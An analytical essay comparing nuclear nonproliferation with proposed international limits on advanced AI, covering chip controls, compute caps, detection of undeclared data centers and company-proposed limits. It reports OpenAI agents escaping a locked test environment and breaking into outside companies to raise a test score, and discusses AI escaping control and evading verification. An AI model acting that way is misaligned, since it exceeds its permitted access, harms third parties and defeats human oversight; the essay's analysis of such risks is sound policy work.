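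| Protection by allies | States without reliable protection seek a bomb | Well, though North Korea began its reactor while it still had Soviet protection |
| Supply controls | Programs that depend on imports stall | Well for Libya; poorly for North Korea, which built its own plants, and Iran, which learned to |
| Economic openness | Closed regimes seek a bomb | Well for all four, but it does not show why only North Korea succeeded |
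| Leaders' psychology | Proud, fearful leaders seek a bomb | Plausible, but Iran halted its weapons work in 2003 under the same supreme leader |
| Weak institutions | Programs are slow and wasteful | Well for Iraq and Libya; North Korea was slow but succeeded |
| Norms | Members hold back | Poorly, although all four hid their work, presumably because they expected others to react |
| Need and chance | All four want a bomb, and only one that can deter an attack gets it | Well, if North Korea counts as strong |
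| Joint enforcement | Violators suffer when the great powers agree, and escape when they do not | Well for Iraq in 1991 and for North Korea in 2003 |

Four cases are too few to decide among eight explanations, particularly when several predict the same outcome. But a state's need for a bomb and its chance of building one together explain the most, and later events have supported that explanation. In 2016 Debs and Monteiro described Iran as too weak and isolated to build a bomb without provoking an attack. Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025, before it had one. Debs and Monteiro also warned that a state strong enough to attack easily may do so on mere suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

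Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran are an unfair test of the norm against nuclear weapons. It did little to restrain them, but its successes would be among states like Sweden, which could have built nuclear weapons and did not cheat.

### The cascade that did not come

In a cascade, one country's bomb frightens its neighbors into building their own, and their bombs frighten others. This has happened on a small scale. China's 1964 test made India, Taiwan, Japan and Australia more interested in nuclear weapons. India built a bomb, and Pakistan followed. Iran's weapons-related work began during its war with Iraq, which had its own program.

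By the early 2000s many experts expected more states to defect. A United Nations panel warned in 2004 that the treaty system might soon erode beyond repair and produce a "cascade of proliferation". *The Nuclear Tipping Point*, a book by American scholars published the same year, studied eight countries that might reconsider their restraint: Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Of these, only Syria is known to have pursued a bomb since then, and it had probably started before the book appeared.

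North Korea's first test, in 2006, seemed to make a cascade of new nuclear states more likely. A week later Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that another 20 or 30 states could develop nuclear weapons in a very short time. Some American commentators urged Japan to build a bomb.

Japan had more than enough plutonium to build nuclear weapons. It still holds over 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities, all under inspection. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japan's foreign minister and the ruling party's policy chief called for a debate on nuclear weapons, but Prime Minister Shinzo Abe immediately said that Japan would keep its policy of not having them. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice flew to Tokyo and promised that the United States would meet the "full range" of its commitments. South Korea also asked for reassurance, and two days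 after Rice's promise it got a joint statement with the United States that mentioned "extended deterrence", the policy of using American nuclear forces to protect an ally.

North Korea's nuclear test changed less for Japan and South Korea than forecasters assumed. North Korean artillery could already reach Seoul, North Korean missiles could reach Japan, and American nuclear weapons protected both countries. A Japanese or South Korean bomb would have added little to that protection and would have put it at risk. Both countries also ran large nuclear power industries on imported uranium, which suppliers could have cut off.

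Japan could also get some of a bomb's benefits without building one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons can gain influence from its nuclear program. It can threaten to build weapons if others push it too far. It can make others fear that it would respond to an attack by building weapons and striking back. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has a bomb. Japan has mostly benefited from the first, without having to state the threat. Iran's experience suggests that this works better for a country that already has a strong ally.

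Governments also tightened the rules after most of the big failures. After the discoveries in Iraq, exporters agreed in 1992 to control equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with reactors and fuel only if they accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. In 2004, prompted by the exposure of Khan's network, the Security Council ordered every state to outlaw such trade and control its exports.

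These reactions help explain why defections did not spread, even though Kaplow's theory implies that cheating by some members should encourage others. Exposed cheating also alarms the governments that can act against it. Nicholas Miller has called the fear of nuclear dominoes a self-defeating prophecy, because it led the United States to work harder to stop proliferation from spreading. If he is right, the danger may have been real even though the predicted cascades did not happen.

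### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea is now the American ally most often discussed as a candidate to build nuclear weapons. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said the country might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. Washington had offered Park much the same exchange in the 1970s.

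The exchange did not end the debate. By 2025 about three-quarters of South Koreans polled supported having nuclear weapons. North Korea now has missiles that may be able to reach American cities, which revives a question de Gaulle asked Eisenhower in 1959, whether an American president would risk his own cities to defend an ally's. Donald Trump's complaints about the cost of alliances have added to the doubt.

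Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has opposed building a bomb. But in November 2025 the United States agreed to support South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines and a process that could lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civilian use. American governments had resisted South Korean reprocessing since the 1970s. The agreement may satisfy a government that wants reassurance and a more secure fuel supply, but it could also bring a future government much closer to a weapon.

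Opinion polls overstate the risk, since most have no question on whether people would accept sanctions and the possible loss of American protection. Still, South Korea is a hard ally to threaten. It is richer and better equipped than North Korea, and Debs and Monteiro's logic implies that more protection would work better than threats of abandonment.

Saudi Arabia has been more explicit about its conditions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible, and he repeated the point in 2023. In September 2025, Israel bombed a target in Qatar, which hosts a large American base. Days later, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan. Two months after that, Saudi Arabia and the United States announced that they had completed negotiations on civilian nuclear cooperation. The two governments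 had long disagreed over whether Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium.

Saudi Arabia has little nuclear industry and would need years to build a bomb on its own. Pakistan's protection might reduce the Saudis' need for a bomb or shield a Saudi program while it was still vulnerable, depending on how reliable they think Pakistan is. The prince's condition is hard to apply now that nobody can verify Iran's uranium. The scholar Sina Azodi warned in 2026 that an Iranian withdrawal from the treaty could encourage others in the region to seek weapons, and a Saudi government might not wait for proof that Iran had a bomb.

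European politicians have raised similar doubts about American protection. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options related to nuclear weapons. That month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss whether France's arsenal could protect neighboring countries. A French guarantee would be a substitute for building their own weapons if those countries trusted it.

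### Are the old conditions still there?

Pessimists can accept nearly everything in the theories of restraint and still expect more nuclear states. If countries abstained because of American protection, American military dominance and cooperation between the great powers, they may stop abstaining as those conditions weaken. Debs and Monteiro, for example, expected the spread of nuclear weapons to stay slow only as long as the United States remained the dominant conventional military power.

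The joint enforcement that Coe and Vaynman describe is in trouble. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China could lead to the unchecked spread of nuclear weapons. She still sees a path to cooperation, because it would serve all three countries. But CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) called the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China dim. Kimball points out that in 2026, for the first time since 1972, no agreed limits apply to the American and Russian arsenals.

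China's position may matter most. Maddux and Macdonald, discussing the model, ask whether China will want to help the United States enforce the rule, as the Soviet Union did. China's record is mixed, since it shielded North Korea in 2003, voted for sanctions after the 2006 test and opposed reporting Iran in 2026. But it would have strong reasons to oppose nuclear weapons in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The great powers might therefore keep cooperating against some countries while protecting others, which would leave US allies under more pressure to abstain than US enemies.

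Optimists can answer that pessimists have been wrong since the 1960s, and that no country is known to have started a weapons program since Syria. Relations between Washington and Moscow have been bad since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, yet other states have not yet rushed to build bombs. Some causes of restraint also do not depend on the great powers. Brazil still has no serious enemy, and exporting countries still have much to lose by seeking a bomb.

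But the current warnings deserve more weight than the forecasts of the 1960s, which rested on technical ability alone, because they concern particular governments whose reasons for abstaining are weakening. A South Korean or Saudi bomb is still far from inevitable. The United States stopped Park's program early, while the program still depended on foreign suppliers. South Korea today has much more industry and expertise of its own, and would be considerably harder to stop once it had started.

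## Which conditions of nuclear restraint hold for advanced AI

The conditions that kept most states from building nuclear weapons are weakening. Some researchers and AI companies still hope to create similar conditions for advanced AI. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, which they think could escape human control.

Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, a calculation that can run for months on thousands of specialized chips. An agreement could therefore restrict those chips and the computing power they supply ("compute"), roughly as the NPT system restricts uranium and plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use the comparison to identify what would fail, which can be useful even where the two technologies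 differ.

### The argument over the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important strategic use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI has no input like enriched uranium that a few governments can keep from everyone else. AI also gains value gradually as it improves, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position.

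Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Controls on AI chips can delay a competitor but also give it a reason to find substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

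Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, agrees that the analogy breaks down quickly. IAEA inspectors know which nuclear activities could lead to a bomb, but experts have not agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. He still draws limited lessons. Weak rules can grow stronger, as the nuclear rules did over three decades. Regulators should look for the choke point, which for AI is most likely compute. Governments sometimes choose not to build what they could, so norms of caution are worth encouraging.

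Horowitz and Kahn are right about AI in general, since no inspection agency could keep ordinary AI software from spreading. Their argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make the value of having it more like that of having a bomb, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. How much the nuclear record matters therefore depends partly on how seriously one takes that possibility.

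### A scarce input that inspectors can count

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that suppliers of AI chips are even more concentrated than suppliers of nuclear goods. Each kind of dual-use equipment on the main nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so they could be controlled without affecting most of the electronics industry. AI companies also have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, which gives suppliers continuing influence over them.

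Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Belfield thinks that the smuggling is fairly small and that Chinese self-sufficiency is years or decades away. Either way, the present concentration gives governments some time to act, but they cannot count on it lasting.

Chips are also harder to trace than plutonium. They are not radioactive, so inspectors could not wipe a surface and learn what had happened there, as they did at Yongbyon. Anyone who steals a trained model can copy the file and run it with far less computing power than training took, whereas each new bomb needs its own nuclear material. Control over chips therefore works best before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

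### Two designs for an agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Like the NPT's, their preamble warns of a catastrophe and promises access to the technology's safe uses. Article I states the main commitment, as the NPT's does, but is stricter because the drafters think even one violation could be catastrophic. It bars members from developing superintelligence or obstructing reasonable efforts to stop others from doing so.

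The draft bans new training runs that take more than 10^24 basic arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded it about fourfold. Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable in general.

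Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows instead from the NPT's export rule in Article III. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. They would first set up a registry to track each chip from factory to data center, which could initially rely on reports from just six companies. Audits and security features built into the chips would come later.

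| | Superintelligence draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10^24 operations | No large sales of advanced chips to countries outside the safeguards |
| Founding members | The United States and China | The United States and allied chip producers |
| Effect on the leading companies | They would have to stop building more capable general models | They could continue, with regulators checking their largest training runs |
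| Reward for joining | Use of existing AI and supervised access to chips | Access to each new generation of chips |

Belfield's design is closer to the NPT as it has worked in practice, because the leaders keep the technology and control who else gets it. He expects complaints about unfairness, perhaps from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and more tension with China. Scher and colleagues ask the leaders themselves to stop, which is more like the disarmament that governments agreed to negotiate under Article VI of the NPT. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

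### Finding sites that nobody declared

Both designs require inspectors to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored sites, making sure new chips go to such sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are technically feasible, partly because few factories make advanced chips and only three companies make the special memory those chips need. Finding undeclared chips is harder, as finding undeclared uranium was in Iraq.

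Their figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world.

| What Epoch AI could establish | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company that owned them | 15.7 million | 78 percent |
| The site that housed them | About 3 million | 15 percent |
| No specific owner | 4.5 million | 22 percent |

Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the chips in the last row to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were about as powerful as H100s, they could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies should be able to find more. But inspectors who know who owns a chip still have to find out which building it is in.

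Satellite images can reveal large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data center with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips draws around 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s and much harder to find below that.

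That threshold rests on a single open study with a small sample, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undeclared sites of up to 100,000 H100s, though they think one that large would be hard to keep secret. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

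Under the superintelligence draft, inspectors would have to find much smaller sites than this. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in a little over two days, and 1,000 could do it in about 23 days. A site too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore break the cap within a month. The draft proposes adding sales records, power data, whistleblowers and intelligence to the search. Nuclear inspectors have also depended on such outside leads, which often came late.

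Some researchers are more hopeful about verification for advanced AI. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which Hatz summarizes, compared it with verification in nuclear arms control. Baker thought governments could make the problem no harder than those they had handled before if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

### A cap that better algorithms wear down

A limit on training compute would get weaker every year even if everyone obeyed it. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable system with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number has been falling about threefold a year. For a system that takes 10^24 operations today:

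*operations needed after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t*

The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because so few chips would take too long to reach the cap. The table shows how that safety margin would shrink if the trend continued, again assuming the chips run at half speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
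| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the requirement would fall below 10^22 operations, so training would no longer need approval under the draft. Meanwhile, a legal training run at the cap would produce a system that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations to train with today's methods, four times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

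Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress in one step. Better chips and methods of training across scattered machines add to the problem because they let the same computing power fit into smaller sites.

A bomb's material requirements have changed far less, because the physics of a chain reaction limits how much a designer can save. The IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's figures for the plutonium needed to make a bomb differ only twofold, which is less than AI researchers have been saving each year. Nuclear cheating did get easier in another respect, since centrifuge plants are smaller and use much less electricity than the earlier gaseous diffusion plants. But inspectors could improve their methods for decades without having to revise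 the amount of material they were looking for.

An AI cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year just to hold capabilities constant, which is a problem for Robichaud's hope that weak rules can harden over time. Under the draft, the head of a technical agency could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow algorithmic progress too. Members would ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and monitored training could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, and this one would be far harder to check than a stock of uranium,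 since someone can keep an idea in a notebook. But without such a ban, the compute cap would probably not last long.

### Where permitted work ends

The NPT's line between peaceful and forbidden work is blurred, as Iran showed by enriching uranium to 60 percent in inspected plants. But the end product of forbidden work, a nuclear explosive, is a recognizable device, and governments knew by 1945 what one could do.

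Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, or whether more training of the present kind ever would. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It therefore assumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build one. This gives inspectors a number to check, much as the significant quantity does for nuclear material, but the number is much less closely tied to the danger. The draft describes its limits as guesses, deliberately set low.

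Robichaud adds that separating military from peaceful uses would not solve the problem, because safety researchers are just as worried about civilian systems that do things their makers did not intend. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI, which revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score on a security test. No government had ordered an attack, and a rule against military AI would not have covered the test.

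A country could also obey the draft while keeping a large stock of monitored chips, then expel the inspectors and perhaps train a forbidden system quickly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the time needed to perhaps a decade or more, but would also end most of the permitted uses. Their compromise would leave the leading countries with considerable latency, as the 2015 deal left Iran with its centrifuges.

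### What abstainers would give up

Most NPT members gave up a weapon they did not need and could still build reactors. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so even those reactors matter only moderately. Countries would give up more under AI restrictions, because the methods that might lead to superintelligence also produce better tools for medicine, science and office work.

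The superintelligence draft is meant to limit what members give up by letting people keep using existing systems and letting developers build specialized ones, such as software for self-driving cars. Members would lose the next generation of general-purpose models, on which AI companies have staked enormous sums. The draft acknowledges that its plan gives up real benefits and would hurt industry and financial markets.

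In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) ask whether countries could benefit from AI without having the technology themselves. A company can let foreign customers use a model over the internet without handing over the model or the chips. This is easier to arrange than sharing nuclear technology, but it leaves customers dependent on a supplier that can cut them off. Under Belfield's plan, a country that followed the rules could also buy the chips, so it would give up much less than under a halt.

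### A rule that would bind the strongest

The NPT let its strongest members keep their weapons, but a halt to advanced AI would put the heaviest restrictions on the United States and China, the two countries whose cooperation it needs most.

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked through international arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century for a case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They found no clear example. The treaties that seem to be exceptions cost the great powers little:

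- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that might harm the user's own side, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons as a better deterrent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in space at a time when the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting weapons there. It restricted deployment and left development alone.
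- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

They see a stronger precedent for what they call "NPT+". A small club of leading states would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading and share some of its benefits with other states as compensation. This would require less of the leading states and need less intrusive inspection. It would help most if the danger levels off as the technology matures, as happened with nuclear arsenals, where another warhead eventually added little. If each improvement keeps bringing a military advantage, members would go on racing each other.

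The lack of a precedent is a serious objection to a halt, but it does not show that a halt is impossible. The history of biological weapons suggests that great powers will give up a weapon more readily if it endangers its owner. According to Scher and colleagues, superintelligence would endanger everyone, including whoever built it, so leaders who believed them would have a selfish reason to stop. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

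Both governments also have reason to fear stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for a company elsewhere to catch up.

Even if the United States and China signed the draft, either could block its enforcement. A council of the two countries would approve surprise inspections, and its decisions would need both votes. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as permanent members of the Security Council can veto resolutions against themselves. The draft does let each country keep gathering its own intelligence about the other.

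In a 2025 study that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed on nonproliferation only after each could destroy the other. The United States had proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946, but the proposal failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. China might see a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies in much the same way.

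### Protection for those who hold back

Many US allies gave up the bomb because they had American protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller countries might need similar guarantees and a share of the economic benefits to stay out of advanced AI. That seems achievable for countries that are unlikely to lead anyway. But no stronger power could protect the United States or China if the other cheated. Each would have to depend on inspection and on its ability to restart its own program in time.

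A promise of protection might also be worth less with advanced AI than with nuclear weapons. The United States can still protect South Korea from a nuclear-armed North Korea by threatening to retaliate. If superintelligence is as powerful as the draft warns it could be, retaliation after someone has built it could come too late. In the draft, protection therefore means a commitment to stop the violator before it succeeds. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

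Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think that rivals could deter each other from seeking a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. This would not require trust in a treaty, but each side would have to notice a dangerous project early and judge it correctly. The attacks on Osirak and Iran, and the false alarm over Iraq in 2002, give little reason to rely on that.

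### Limits proposed by the companies

AI companies have begun to suggest limits of their own. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that its AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. In late July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

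In November Pachocki proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. Each company would promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough.

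OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, supports limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

A limit based on perplexity can account for better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. If a better algorithm trains a stronger model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity usually falls, so the improvement counts toward the limit. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

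But companies measure perplexity after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks, to make it better at work such as science and programming. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this later progress matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. A perplexity cap might therefore at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

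Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises similar objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. A limit that combined several measures would be harder to get around, but it would also give companies more to argue about.

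These plans also depend on companies that compete with one another. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that restraint is easier to enforce on companies than on states in one respect, because a court or regulator can punish a company that breaks the law. The proposed limits are so far voluntary, though, and a company that measured its own models' perplexity would be checking its own compliance.

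Outside checks are at an early stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much of the research AI does itself. They could learn things that satellite images and chip registries would not show, but the company chose to invite them, and its competitors have no obligation to do the same.

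## How many defections an AI agreement could survive

The NPT has survived one member building the bomb and at least four others trying to. Most governments still value it, because nuclear deterrence can work even with one more nuclear state. North Korea has had the bomb for twenty years without using it, presumably because its leaders expect retaliation.

An agreement on superintelligence may have no margin for defections. The threat of retaliation can restrain a government that controls its weapon, but it might not restrain an AI that had escaped its makers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts from this worry. According to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the superintelligence draft at MIRI, therefore write that a breakout "cannot be allowed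 to happen even once", a standard the nuclear rules have never met.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 treaty members could have built nuclear weapons. Five of them tried (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and one succeeded. Each capable state then had a 12.5 percent chance of trying and a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding. Now give the same odds to ten governments or companies that could build a superintelligence, each acting independently:

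*chance that nobody tries = 0.875^10 = about 26 percent*

*chance that nobody succeeds = 0.975^10 = about 78 percent*

There is a 22 percent chance of at least one success among the ten actors, but only about a 2.5 percent chance of two or more. If an agreement can survive one success, its chance of failure therefore falls from 22 percent to about 2.5 percent, even though the actors behave the same way.

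| Change to the example | Nobody tries | Nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 78% |
| 2 actors instead of 10 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 actors instead of 10 | 7% | 60% |
| 25 capable states in the nuclear record instead of 40 | 11% | 66% |
| Enforcement halves an attempt's chance of success | 26% | 88% |
| Enforcement also halves the number of attempts | 52% | 94% |

Keeping the number of capable actors small helps a good deal, which is one argument for controlling chips. Better enforcement helps too, but for a 99 percent chance that none of the ten actors succeeds, it would have to cut each one's chance of success to about 0.1 percent, one twenty-fifth of the figure in the nuclear record.

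The ten actors might not be independent. A much cheaper training method, or a break between the United States and China, could tempt several to defect at once. Suppose such an event has a 10 percent chance of happening and gives each actor a 25 percent chance of success, and that nobody succeeds without it. Each actor's overall odds are still 2.5 percent. The chance that nobody succeeds rises to 91 percent, but the chance of two or more successes triples to about 8 percent. Clustering therefore slightly helps an agreement that cannot survive any success, but it hurts the nuclear rules, which can survive one but perhaps not several.

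That result assumes the shared cause leaves the average odds unchanged, but the shared cause could easily raise them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a decade in which AI helps governments hide bomb programs more than it helps others find them. If two or three additional states take advantage of this, the cumulative risk in the most extreme scenario more than triples, and the chance of undetected proliferation reaches 76 percent.

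These figures are not forecasts. With one success among 40 states, a 95 percent confidence interval for a state's chance of success runs from under 0.1 percent to about 13 percent, so the chance that none of ten actors succeeds could be anywhere from 24 to 99 percent. The count of 40 states is itself a guess, the nuclear success rate covers more than fifty years, and an AI company would have different reasons to cheat than Saddam Hussein's Iraq did.

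People also learn from failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers using the same formula to estimate whether any of several AI systems will cause a disaster, but rejects it partly because developers who catch one attempt will guard against the next. Governments did something similar after Iraq's defection, when they adopted the Additional Protocol. But people can only learn this way if the early attempts fail.

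### Would one success be enough?

Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If only one success in ten led to catastrophe, the 22 percent risk in the example would fall to about 2.5 percent. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so this reply lowers the estimated risk but does little to change their conclusion.

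A defector might also be too far behind to matter. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends an agreement called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted. A secret project of that size would face rivals with about 65 times as many chips. The group gives such a project less than a 10 percent chance of winning in its scenario. A reader of the group's blog objected that a government might join and cheat anyway, just to slow its rival down.

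A secret project can catch up with the leading countries more easily if they halt than if they keep advancing under inspection. With 300,000 chips as powerful as H100s, it could reach the superintelligence draft's training cap in about two hours. If the danger begins at a certain level of capability, a defector could cause a catastrophe without overtaking the other countries.

Stronger AI elsewhere might contain a dangerous system, for instance by detecting its attacks and repairing the weaknesses it exploits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and its results depend heavily on whether such containment works. In one version, the first country to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field can end the danger from both countries' programs. A two-year pause with continued safety research then leaves a 7 percent chance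 of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in an open race. In the other version, the follower's program stays dangerous until it is complete, and the chance after the same pause is 79 percent. The inputs come from a pessimistic scenario, so the difference between the two pause results is more informative than either number.

Scher and colleagues doubt that containment would work. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper than any defense against them, and defenders may need years to prepare even where they would eventually win. A halt would also stop the defenders' AI from improving. Letting the leaders advance under supervision would keep them ahead of a defector, but would mean accepting some of the risk a halt is meant to avoid.

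Delay could be valuable even if restraint eventually ended. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects a complete halt to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly under worse conditions. The project therefore wants safety research to continue during the slowdown. In the more hopeful version of Gan's model, even a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent.

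But a pause can also make the eventual race faster. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the rules broke down. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions limiting the computing power itself as one remedy. Delay is therefore most useful if people spend the time on safety research and the stock of chips does not grow much.

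### Months instead of years

Nuclear programs gave other governments years to react. North Korea took 26 years from starting work on its reactor to its first test, and Iraq still had no bomb after ten. An AI program could move much faster. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), the shortest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, and the fastest leading AI data center completed so far took about four months. A member that already had monitored chips would not have to build anything first.

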